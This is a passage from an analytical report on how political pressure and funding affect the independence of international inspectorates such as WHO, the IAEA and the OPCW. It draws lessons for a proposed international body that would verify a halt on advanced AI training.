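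During SARS in 2003, WHO staff sounded an alarm without the legal authority to do so and criticized China in public. They were more cautious about COVID-19 in 2020, even though they had that authority by then. This fits Lall's finding that written powers are a poor guide to independence in practice. China had also become much richer and more influential by 2020, which fits Stone's view that a powerful member can get its way informally when its interests are at stake.

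But the evidence for capture is weaker than that comparison suggests. WHO issued its first global alert over SARS in March 2003, about four months after the earliest cases, whereas Tedros declared the Covid-19 emergency within about a month of the first reports from Wuhan. When he declared it, WHO knew of only 98 cases outside China. The week's delay could reflect deference, but it could also reflect a divided committee and uncertainty. Most governments did little in the weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

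WHO's officials had another reason to be polite. They needed China's permission to send experts to Wuhan, and they needed China's laboratories for information about the virus. They might have lost both by criticising China publicly. Flattering China in exchange for access could have been a sensible way to serve all the members, but from outside it would have looked the same as obedience to China. The emergency powers did not remove this difficulty, because the Director-General could raise an alarm without China's agreement but could not obtain the evidence for one. Inspectors for a halt body would be in the same position if they could accuse a government on their own authority but needed its permission to enter the next data centre.

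## Can an inspector's finding stand against a powerful state? The IAEA's record

WHO's experts needed China's permission to reach Wuhan, whereas IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear sites, and their findings can reach the UN Security Council. But an accurate finding may fail to convince other governments, or it may convince most of them and still not change what a powerful state does. Such failures occurred in the agency's two hardest cases, Iraq and Iran.

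### From the inspector to the Security Council

A country that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA check the declaration. Inspectors measure the material, review camera footage and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic specks of uranium. When something doesn't match the declaration, they ask the state to explain, and the exchange can last for years. If the answers don't satisfy them, their report goes to the deputy in charge of safeguards, then to the Director General and then to the Board, according to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*. The Board rules on it by a majority of the votes cast.

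Fisher (2023) and New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* both interpret the Statute as requiring the Board to report any breach to the Security Council. But Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) found that no case up to then had followed the Statute's procedure. Governments have been reluctant to define non-compliance precisely, which leaves the Board free to wait. The Board learned in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for eighteen years, but did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005 or report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

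Since 2003 the secretariat has not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance". It describes what the inspectors found and leaves the verdict to the Board. Findlay approves of this because it protects the staff's technical reputation and makes governments take responsibility for the accusation. But a finding becomes official only when governments vote for it, so the accused state can always call it political.

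By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Romanian and Libyan cases hardly tested the agency, since both states disclosed their own violations. South Korea and Egypt had also carried out undeclared experiments, but the Board did not find either in non-compliance. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium to 77%, not far below weapons grade. The amounts were tiny and South Korea cooperated, so leniency was defensible, but an accused government can point out that South Korea is an American ally.

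An inspected state without powerful allies can interfere mainly at the start, by delaying its answers, cleaning a site before inspectors arrive or keeping them out. A powerful state can interfere at every stage. It can give the inspectors intelligence or withhold it, work for or against a candidate for Director General, and gather votes on the Board. If it is one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, it can also veto action there. After the Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, the Council did nothing because Russia and China were opposed.

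The strongest states are also largely exempt from inspection. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspection only at sites they choose to offer. The agency has therefore never had to report that one of them was diverting material to weapons. A halt body would have to make that kind of accusation if an American or Chinese company broke the rules with its government's help. The IAEA came closest to this in 2003, when it contradicted the United States' accusation that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

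### Iraq

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed, and inspectors returned after four years away. The IAEA, headed by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear inspections. A separate UN team under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites.

The American case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme relied heavily on two pieces of evidence. The first was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the Bush administration said were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors examined the tubes, the purchasing records and the workshops, and concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for artillery rockets, as it claimed. Experts in the US Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence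 bureau had already doubted the centrifuge theory.

The second was a set of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium. The United States did not give the IAEA copies until February. The agency's staff soon established that the letters were forgeries, partly by checking names and dates against public information. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before its date.

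On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapon programme". Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, replied that the agency had been close to clearing Iraq in 1991 as well. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong." The invasion began on 20 March.

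Powell and Cheney had some reason to doubt the agency, given its past. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. At that time, however, inspectors saw little beyond what Iraq declared, while in 2003 they could go anywhere without notice.

ElBaradei was right. After the invasion, an American-led team of more than a thousand people searched Iraq and interviewed its scientists. The team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

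It is harder to judge whether governments believed the inspectors. The United States, Britain and Spain dropped their resolution to authorize the war because they could not find nine votes for it, and several governments that refused to support it cited the inspectors' progress. But France and Russia had their own reasons to oppose the war and might have done so whatever ElBaradei reported. The inspectors' findings at least made it harder for undecided members to vote yes, which helped deny Washington the Council's approval, but they did not delay the invasion.

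The agency's task was also difficult because inspectors cannot prove that no hidden centrifuge exists. ElBaradei had asked in January for a few more months, and each clean inspection would have made a hidden programme less likely without ruling it out. A government that has already decided to act can always treat the remaining doubt as decisive. A halt body would face the same difficulty if Washington were convinced that China had a secret training run and inspectors kept finding no evidence of one.

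### Removing a head, and failing to remove one

The Iraq dispute overlapped with two American attempts to remove the head of an inspectorate. The first succeeded in removing José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the founding head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on chemical weapons. Member states had unanimously reappointed him in 2000, a year before his second term was due to start. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the ban, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while Washington was building its case for war.

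The United States accused Bustani of mismanagement and said he had lost members' confidence. Bustani maintained the real reason was Iraq. A motion against him failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2002, so the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, called a special conference of all members. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count, so the motion easily met the two-thirds requirement, although fewer than half of the 98 governments that took part supported it.

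Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international agencies. In July 2003 it set the dismissal aside. The judges held that letting member states dismiss an agency's head at their discretion would unacceptably harm the agency's independence. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and they awarded him his salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. By then a successor had held the job for a year and the invasion was four months in the past, so the ruling came too late to protect his independence in practice.

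ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005. The Bush administration opposed a third, citing a general policy that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American intelligence had listened to dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats in search of material to use against him. The administration also looked for a rival candidate and sounded out the Australian foreign minister, but nobody had come forward by the deadline at the end of that month. In June 2005, after ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, the United States dropped its objection and the Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October. Even after the United States dropped its objection, he went on arguing for a compromise that would let Iran keep some enrichment.

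Under the voting rules, Washington should have found it easier to block ElBaradei than to dismiss Bustani, but it managed only the dismissal. Dismissing Bustani required two thirds of the votes cast. ElBaradei needed a two-thirds majority of the Board to be appointed, so 12 of its 35 members could have blocked him, but Washington could not find 12. The most likely explanation is that ElBaradei's standing had risen. By 2005 the search of Iraq had publicly proved him right, and European governments wanted a Director General whom Iran would talk to. Few people had heard of Bustani, and 43 governments found it convenient to abstain. This fits Alter's view that a trustee's reputation makes threats against it less effective, although ElBaradei gained much of that protection only after the war he had argued against.

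### Choosing a friendly head

A powerful state can avoid such a fight by helping to elect someone it trusts. In July 2009, Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat whom the United States supported, won the election to succeed ElBaradei with exactly the number of votes he needed. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later obtained, the US mission in Vienna reported that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. In an earlier leaked cable, the mission described the months before he took office as a chance to influence his thinking before the agency's bureaucracy did.

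The cables are better evidence of what American diplomats hoped for than of what Amano did. Diplomats like to report success, and a candidate who needs the votes of two thirds of the Board has reason to sound agreeable to everyone. The October cable also recorded that he expected to have to make concessions to developing countries.

His record is mixed. In 2011 he published a much more detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons research than ElBaradei had been willing to release, which pleased Washington. In 2015 his final assessment found that Iran's coordinated weapons work had ended in 2003, and that there was no credible sign of any weapons work after 2009. From 2016 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of its nuclear deal with the major powers, even after President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. An agency under Washington's control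 would hardly have kept reporting this. But Iran already distrusted the inspectors, and it could still cite the cables as a reason.

### Whose intelligence?

The IAEA has laboratories and buys commercial satellite images, but it has no spies and cannot intercept communications. It depends heavily on what other governments choose to tell it about sites that a state has hidden. The Niger letters showed the risk of this dependence, but the agency's staff guarded against it by checking the documents before relying on them.

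Evidence is harder to check when the state that supplied it restricts who can see it. From 2005 the United States and others gave the agency documents on Iran's alleged weapons research, but they often forbade it to give Iran copies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) reports that Iran questioned the authenticity of some of this evidence. Iran also said that answering the agency's questions would expose sensitive information about its conventional arms. So inspectors were asking Iran to rebut documents it could not examine, and Iran had an excuse not to answer.

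The agency was in a stronger position over Turquzabad, a district near Tehran, because its inspectors had collected the evidence themselves. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a warehouse there held secret nuclear equipment. Inspectors followed up on his claim by taking samples in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

Even this method can be biased. If the United States and Israel supply most of the tips, inspectors will mostly look where those two governments want them to. The inspectors' findings could all be accurate while violations by the two governments' allies went unnoticed. This problem would be acute for a halt body, because the best information about smuggled chips and hidden data centres would come from the American and Chinese intelligence services, each keen to expose the other side.

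Information can also leak from inspectors to spies. In the 1990s American intelligence used an earlier UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The disclosure of this in 1999 destroyed what was left of the team's credibility as a neutral body, and the Security Council replaced the team. Iran raised a similar fear in November 2026. It wrote to the IAEA to stress the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

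### Iran: from a finding to two wars

By 2025 the agency had spent about six years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 31 May its Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board an assessment. In it, the agency concluded that three locations had been part of a secret, organized nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Material or contaminated equipment from that programme had stayed at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

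On 12 June, 19 Board members supported a finding of non-compliance, Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, and 11 members abstained, according to MyJoyOnline. The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cited Iran's failure to cooperate, inaccurate explanations and extensive cleaning of sites. It also said the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. But the Board postponed its report to the Security Council. Iran responded with plans for a new enrichment site, DW reported.

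Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board had accused Iran of failing to account for material and past activities, not of building a bomb. Grossi said within days that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. US intelligence agencies had also judged in March that Iran was not building a bomb, but Trump publicly said they were wrong.

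Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. When the Board passed another resolution that month, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections at the bombed sites might resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. This second war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran that month, and when it resumed in early June, it visited only the Bushehr power reactor. The IAEA (2026) said that by then it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the sites bombed in 2025. This means that if inspectors found uranium there, they could not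 be sure they had found all of it.

In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The inspections of the bombed sites did not take place. Iran's foreign ministry says that the United States broke the memorandum within two weeks.

On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The next day Russia and China opposed a call in the Council to revive the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. Russia's envoy said his country would not let sanctions return "under any circumstances" (The National 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate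 UN Iran sanctions committee*).

### The charges of bias

Iran and Russia make two different charges against the agency, often without distinguishing them. One is that its staff are partial. In an official statement given in IRNA's *Tehran* (2025), Iran said that the May 2025 report used information fabricated by Israel. Esmail Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said in November 2026 that the agency wrote one-sided reports under American and European influence and had ignored attacks on Iran's nuclear plants (Anadolu, 2026). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, also considers the agency increasingly partial, according to Press TV's *IAEA’s politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026).

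The other charge is that Western governments use the Board as a weapon. In a speech quoted by Sputnik (2026), Ulyanov told the September meeting that the agency must not become a tool for settling scores, and that it was indecent to report a country to the Security Council after others had bombed its inspected facilities. In *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission in Vienna, the three governments called the 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" and said it had paved the way for the attacks.

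Western governments defend the agency's staff. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) used almost the same words. The four governments added that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. Grossi has rejected the claim that the agency tolerates the attacks, telling the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable and that the agency had no double standards. After the first strikes in 2025, he said that military action was a political decision and had nothing to do with the agency's report.

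Neither praise from the governments that sponsored the resolution nor anger from the accused proves much about whether the agency was impartial. The evidence that the staff were biased is weak. The uranium particles came from the agency's own samples, and the staff had published inconvenient reports about Iraq in 2003 and about Iran's compliance after 2016. Grossi's statement that there was no proof of a weapons effort also weakened the case for the strikes while they were under way.

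The charge against the Board is stronger. The four governments called the report to the Security Council "mandatory" and, in the same speech, praised the Board's patience in postponing it for more than a year. If members can choose when to carry out a duty, they can time it to suit a negotiation. But political timing doesn't make an accusation false, and Iran's conduct gave the Board ample grounds for one.

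The finding probably did not cause the bombing, though it may have made it easier to defend. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. The attack also came a day after the 60-day period Trump had set for negotiations ended, which could explain its timing equally well.

### Accurate, believed, ignored

The central claim of the 2025 finding, that Iran had used undeclared material and failed to account for it, has held up. Iran's formal reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, stressed that the agency had no evidence of diversion to military purposes. That is fair, but it does not explain where the missing material and equipment went.

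Whether states accepted the IAEA's findings on Iran depended more on political alignment than on evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia and China voted with the West in February 2006 to report Iran, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. By 2026 the agency knew more about the secret programme than it had in 2006, yet both countries voted against reporting Iran. Their relations with the United States had worsened and their ties with Iran had grown closer. The bombing of Iran's facilities had also given them a new objection, but they had already opposed the finding in June 2025, before the attacks.

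The finding had little visible effect on the United States and Israel, even though they agreed with it. They did not wait for the Board to send its report or for the Security Council to consider it. The formal process did not determine what Washington did in 2003, when the inspectors contradicted it, or in 2025, when they partly supported it. Mearsheimer would expect this, and so would Stone when the stakes are this high.

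The inspectors also lost their access because of both wars. UN staff left Iraq two days before the invasion. In Iran, inspectors had to cancel a visit to a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which was planned for the day the 2025 strikes began. In November 2026, according to the Associated Press, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

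The agency also cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At that purity, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November they had not verified it for 17 months. Their last visit anywhere in Iran was to Bushehr, on 12–15 September.

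Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, though it reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The threats may be a pretext, since Iran was obstructing inspectors long before it was bombed, but the fear is reasonable, because a government that tells inspectors where its facilities are may be helping an enemy plan an attack. A halt body's register of chips and data centres would create the same risk for any state that did not trust the others to refrain from attacking the listed sites.

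## Does the way an agency is funded decide who controls it?

Iran stopped inspections by refusing inspectors entry, but a member that pays a large part of an agency's budget can also stop them by withholding its contribution. Funding can also influence what an agency does when every member pays. Graham (2015) argues in *Money and multilateralism* that funding rules are a form of governance because they determine who chooses the agency's work.

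When members pay assessed contributions, they decide together how to spend them. With an unrestricted gift, the donor chooses the amount and the members still choose the use. With an earmarked gift, the donor chooses both, so it directs the part of the agency's work that it pays for. If most of the money is earmarked, the members can still meet every year to instruct the agency, but it will spend most of its time on work that individual donors chose. The United Nations once relied mainly on assessed contributions, and Graham thinks the shift to earmarked gifts has made it "increasingly bilateral".

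Donors earmarked 61% of the UN's $60 billion in 2021, and nearly 80% of the money for its aid and development work, according to Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*. The UN's early aid programmes ran on voluntary gifts that donors could not earmark. In the 1960s, the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra money for specific purposes, and the UN changed its rules to accept it. Neither country meant to take control away from the membership. Decades later, donors used the same rules to replace their unrestricted gifts instead of adding to them. The founders of a halt body could easily begin the same process by accepting, for example, a generous gift for a laboratory that everyone wanted.

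Rich states have a particular reason to favor earmarking where they cannot get extra votes. Graham's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* compares international climate funds. Funds attached to development banks give larger contributors more votes. In the UN system, where members expect equality, wealthy states instead sought rules that let donors earmark their contributions.

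Earmarking mostly affects what an agency does, and only indirectly what it concludes. But in an inspectorate, the choice of what to inspect can distort the overall findings. Suppose a halt body's dues pay for 100 inspections a year, half in the United States and half in China, and the United States then pays for another 100, all in China. If one site in ten breaks the rules in each country and inspectors never make a mistake, they will report 5 American breaches and 15 Chinese ones, which makes China look three times as bad even though the rate is the same in both countries.

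### WHO's donors and its dues

According to WHO, dues supplied most of its money for much of its history, but members capped them in recent decades and their real value fell. By 2020–21 they covered only 16% of its budget. Voluntary contributions filled the gap, and WHO reports that donors tightly earmarked 87% of these in 2022–23.

The United States was the World Health Organization's largest contributor in 2022–23, giving $1.284 billion in dues and gifts, according to Health Policy Watch. Germany and the Gates Foundation, a private charity, each gave more than $800 million. Britain and the vaccine fund Gavi were also among the largest contributors. Large donors don't have to attach conditions to their money. Britain's contributions are entirely flexible, according to Third World Network, a campaign group. The group adds that donors also gain influence by lending staff, lobbying and placing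 people in senior jobs, so it is hard to say how much of their influence comes from money.

An agency's largest funder does not necessarily control it. When the United States accused WHO of deferring to China, it was giving WHO far more money than China was. China had a different kind of leverage because it controlled access to Wuhan.

Members have tried to make WHO less dependent on gifts. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues in steps until these cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest (WHO, 2025). They approved a 20% rise for 2024–25 and another 20% for 2026–27, a combined increase of 44%. Tedros, the Director-General, told WHO's Executive Board in February 2026 that he wanted an organization "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors" (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, 2026). He stressed that he did not mean independence from member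 states. He wanted all the members to control WHO together, as most defenders of member control also do.

Assessed contributions seem to be steadier than voluntary ones, because a government that wants to save money will usually start with payments it is free to stop. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 deeply cuts global health spending but slightly raises the country's assessed contribution to WHO.

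### The American exit from WHO

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) blamed WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from member states' political influence.

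The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. Devex, a news service on international development, puts the debt at $260 million, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts it at $278 million. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress allowed withdrawal only with a year's notice and full payment for the current fiscal year. WHO maintains that the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays, but it has no means of collecting the debt.

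WHO lost even more in voluntary contributions. The previous US administration had planned to give $490.3 million for 2024–25 on top of the dues, so the United States could lawfully stop nearly two thirds of the money it had promised.

Before the withdrawal took effect, WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In May 2025, Health Policy Watch reported that it was still $1.5 billion short of the lower figure. Tedros said the gap for salaries alone exceeded $500 million (UN News, 2025). Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* reported that by late January 2026, WHO had cut 1,241 posts, and another 1,162 staff had left or were about to leave through retirement or other moves. At the World Health Assembly, member states warned that staff cuts, which would reach nearly a quarter of the workforce by mid-2026, were weakening WHO's ability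 to respond to emergencies (Health Policy Watch).

Tedros denied that there was a crisis, telling journalists in Geneva on 2 September 2026 that WHO had balanced its budget and that no second wave of cuts was coming, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). He has an obvious reason to reassure staff and donors. But his claim and the members' warning can both be true, because an organization can balance its budget by dismissing so many people that it is too small to handle two epidemics at once.

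The cuts also bring WHO closer to its target for dues without raising any money. If the American share of 22% came to $260.6 million in 2024–25, all members together owed about $1.2 billion. A 20% rise brings this to roughly $1.4 billion, which is about 27% of the original 2026–27 budget but about 34% of the reduced one. Without the American share, that 34% falls to about 26%. Graham expected something like this, predicting that any shift away from earmarked gifts would probably leave the UN system with less money overall.

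China is now WHO's largest assessed contributor, though its voluntary gifts remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). It became the largest because the United States left and a new UN scale of fees raised China's share of the dues from 15% to 20%, as Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* explains. China had resisted the general increase in dues, but in May 2025 it pledged $50 million a year.

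In a planning paper on budgeting without the United States, WHO subtracted the American 22% of dues from the total instead of dividing it among the other members. On that basis, China owes 20 of the remaining 78 percentage points, or about 26% of the dues WHO can expect to collect, which is a larger share than the United States had before it left. But this is only about $280 million over two years, or 7% of the budget, because dues are still a small part of WHO's income. The United States left partly because it thought WHO was too open to political influence, and its departure has made WHO's dues more dependent on China.

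### When members withhold their dues

Dues protect an agency less when members do not pay them. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate whose first head the United States helped to remove in 2002, is short of money because members have not paid all their dues. In November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. She told staff that the largest payer had not made its full contribution for the year. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that missing American payments were the main cause. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December to take stock, and the agency might have to suspend its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

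The numbers fit this explanation. A quarter of the budget is about €21 million. If the United States still owes 22% of the budget, as it did in 2002, its whole contribution is about €18 million, which could account for most but not all of the gap.

Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes US limits on funding for two non-proliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that both directly advanced American security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

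The OPCW's difficulties do not prove that the IAEA has a similar shortfall, but the IAEA would lose about a quarter of its regular budget, which funds most inspections, if the United States stopped paying. It would be hard to cut inspectors' salaries without cutting inspections. If a halt body lost a quarter of its income and did not cut spending on its chip register and laboratories, it would have to reduce inspections by more than a quarter.

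The usual penalty for not paying is weak. Under the IAEA's Statute and the treaty that created the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when its debt equals two full years of contributions. The United States' share of the OPCW's €83 million budget is 22%, so it could owe about €36 million, or 44% of a year's spending, before losing its vote. A government could therefore seriously damage an agency by withholding money and still vote on its budget.

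Publicity is another sanction. The CTBTO, which monitors the ban on nuclear tests, regularly publishes a list of the states that have paid in full. Its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), dated 9 August, includes Germany, France, Israel and Japan. Such a list may embarrass a government that has forgotten to pay or hopes nobody will notice, but it will hardly worry one that withholds money openly.

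### Why a government falls behind

Governments sometimes fail to pay their dues without intending a threat. Some have no money, and war or banking sanctions can prevent others from sending it. The United States has also paid many agencies late since the early 1980s. To make a one-time saving, it moved its payments into the following American fiscal year, which begins in October. If every other member of an agency paid in January, their 78% of the budget would run out in the second week of October. An agency without savings would therefore depend on its largest payer every autumn, even if that payer had no complaint about its work.

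In other cases, the purpose of withholding money is plain. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and suspended its participation and payments. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The pressure appears to have worked, although it was aimed at a decision by governments and not at an inspector's report.

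In 1985 Congress limited American payments to 20% of the budgets of the UN and its agencies unless they gave larger payers more votes on spending. The UN kept its voting rule, but in 1986 it agreed that a committee of members would seek consensus on the outline of the budget, which gave the main payers something close to a veto. Graham's argument about earmarking is similar, since wealthy states that cannot get more votes look for other ways to control spending.

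Withholding money can fail even when its purpose is clear. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the government to stop funding the agency. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its dues, but Palestine remained a member. The law gave American diplomats little to bargain with, because UNESCO could recover the money only by reversing a vote that most of its members had supported.

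A government is more likely to be using its debt as leverage if it names a condition for paying, stopped paying soon after a decision it disliked, and still pays similar agencies. The OPCW case looks more like general cutbacks. The United States limited money to two agencies at once, after praising both, and the reporting describes no OPCW finding that it wants withdrawn. Officials may have made demands in private, though.

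A government's motive for paying late matters less to an agency that has to cancel an inspection. A debt that began innocently can also become leverage later, because a government that owes €18 million can offer to pay it in return for a favour. Staff who foresee this may avoid offending the government even if it has made no threat. The founders of a halt body would therefore need to protect it against late payment for any reason, since they could not expect anyone to prove a motive in time.

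### Fees, levies and endowments

An agency can escape much of this pressure by earning its own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international applications for patents and trademarks, gets more than 90% of its income from applicants' fees. A company that wants patent protection in many countries pays WIPO because this is cheaper and simpler than applying to each country separately. Governments' dues are so small that withholding them would barely affect WIPO's budget.

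The same freedom can protect staff who misjudge what members want. In 2012 governments learned that WIPO had sent computer equipment to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran as technical assistance. American politicians were furious, but the United States supplied well under 1% of WIPO's income, so withholding its dues would have put little pressure on the agency. People who fear slack would see this as a drawback of fee funding.

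A halt body could not easily copy WIPO's reliance on fees, because WIPO's applicants want the service they pay for, while most AI companies would prefer to avoid inspections. If the body charged for permits to train models, it would earn more by granting more of them, and one large company could become its main source of income. Charging for each inspection would be slightly better, but a body short of money might then carry out easy, unnecessary inspections to raise more.

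A levy spreads the cost over a whole industry and does not depend on the agency's decisions about individual firms. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, are financed this way. Each member government reports which companies receive large amounts of oil by sea, and the funds bill those companies directly, so no finance ministry has to approve a payment. But the system depends on these reports, and some governments fail to send them.

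The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, went further in the 1950s and taxed coal and steel producers directly. In both cases it mattered who collected the money, because a national government that collects a levy for an agency can keep the proceeds as easily as it can withhold dues.

A levy on AI chips would be simple to collect, because very few companies design and make the most advanced ones. If sales of covered chips were $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.25% would raise $500 million, more than five times the OPCW's budget. But a halt would probably reduce sales, and if they fell by 60%, the levy would raise only $200 million, just when the body had the most to inspect. A yearly charge on every chip in the register would be steadier, because existing chips would remain after sales fell.

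The countries where the chipmakers are based would still have influence under a levy. The United States could forbid its companies to pay, and the dispute over the shipping charge at the International Maritime Organization shows how strongly it may resist an international fund that companies pay into. But that resistance came before the fund existed. Once companies were paying routinely, a government would have to pass a law or issue an order to stop them, which is more visible than withholding its own contribution.

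An endowment would offer the most protection. Members would pay a large sum at the start, and the agency would live on the investment income. If it could safely spend 4% of the fund each year, the fund would have to be 25 times its annual costs. An agency the size of the OPCW would need about €2.1 billion, and a halt body that cost $500 million a year would need $12.5 billion. Once the endowment was paid in, no member could cut off the agency's income by withholding contributions, but a government could still freeze assets held in its country's banks.

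Members would also lose their main means of correcting the staff, and the staff of a halt body might already be reluctant to see the halt end. The founders could reduce this problem by returning the capital to the members when the halt ended. Governments would then have a financial reason to end it, which would partly offset the staff's reasons to prolong it. A harder problem would be persuading legislatures to pay 25 years of costs in advance for a body that everyone hoped would be temporary.

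### How long a reserve would last

A reserve is a more modest protection, and it can be combined with ordinary dues. Suppose an agency has saved enough to cover 12 months of spending, and a member that pays half of the budget stops paying. The other members still cover half of each month's costs, so the reserve lasts 24 months. If a member that pays 22% stops instead, the reserve lasts 12 ÷ 0.22, or about 55 months.

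The number of months a reserve lasts equals its size, in months of full spending, divided by the missing share of income. The table shows the results for reserves of three sizes. The 42% column combines the 22% American and 20% Chinese shares on the new UN scale.

| Reserve | 22% missing | 42% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 14 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 55 months | 29 months | 24 months |
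| 24 months | 109 months | 57 months | 48 months |

These figures hold only if costs stay the same, everyone else pays on time, and the reserve is full when the trouble starts. A small cut in spending can make the reserve last much longer, but it helps less when the lost payer was larger. If the agency loses a payer that covered 22% of its budget and cuts spending by 10%, the monthly gap falls from 22% to 12% of the old budget, and a 12-month reserve lasts 100 months instead of 55. If the payer covered 50%, the same cut extends the reserve only from 24 months to 30.

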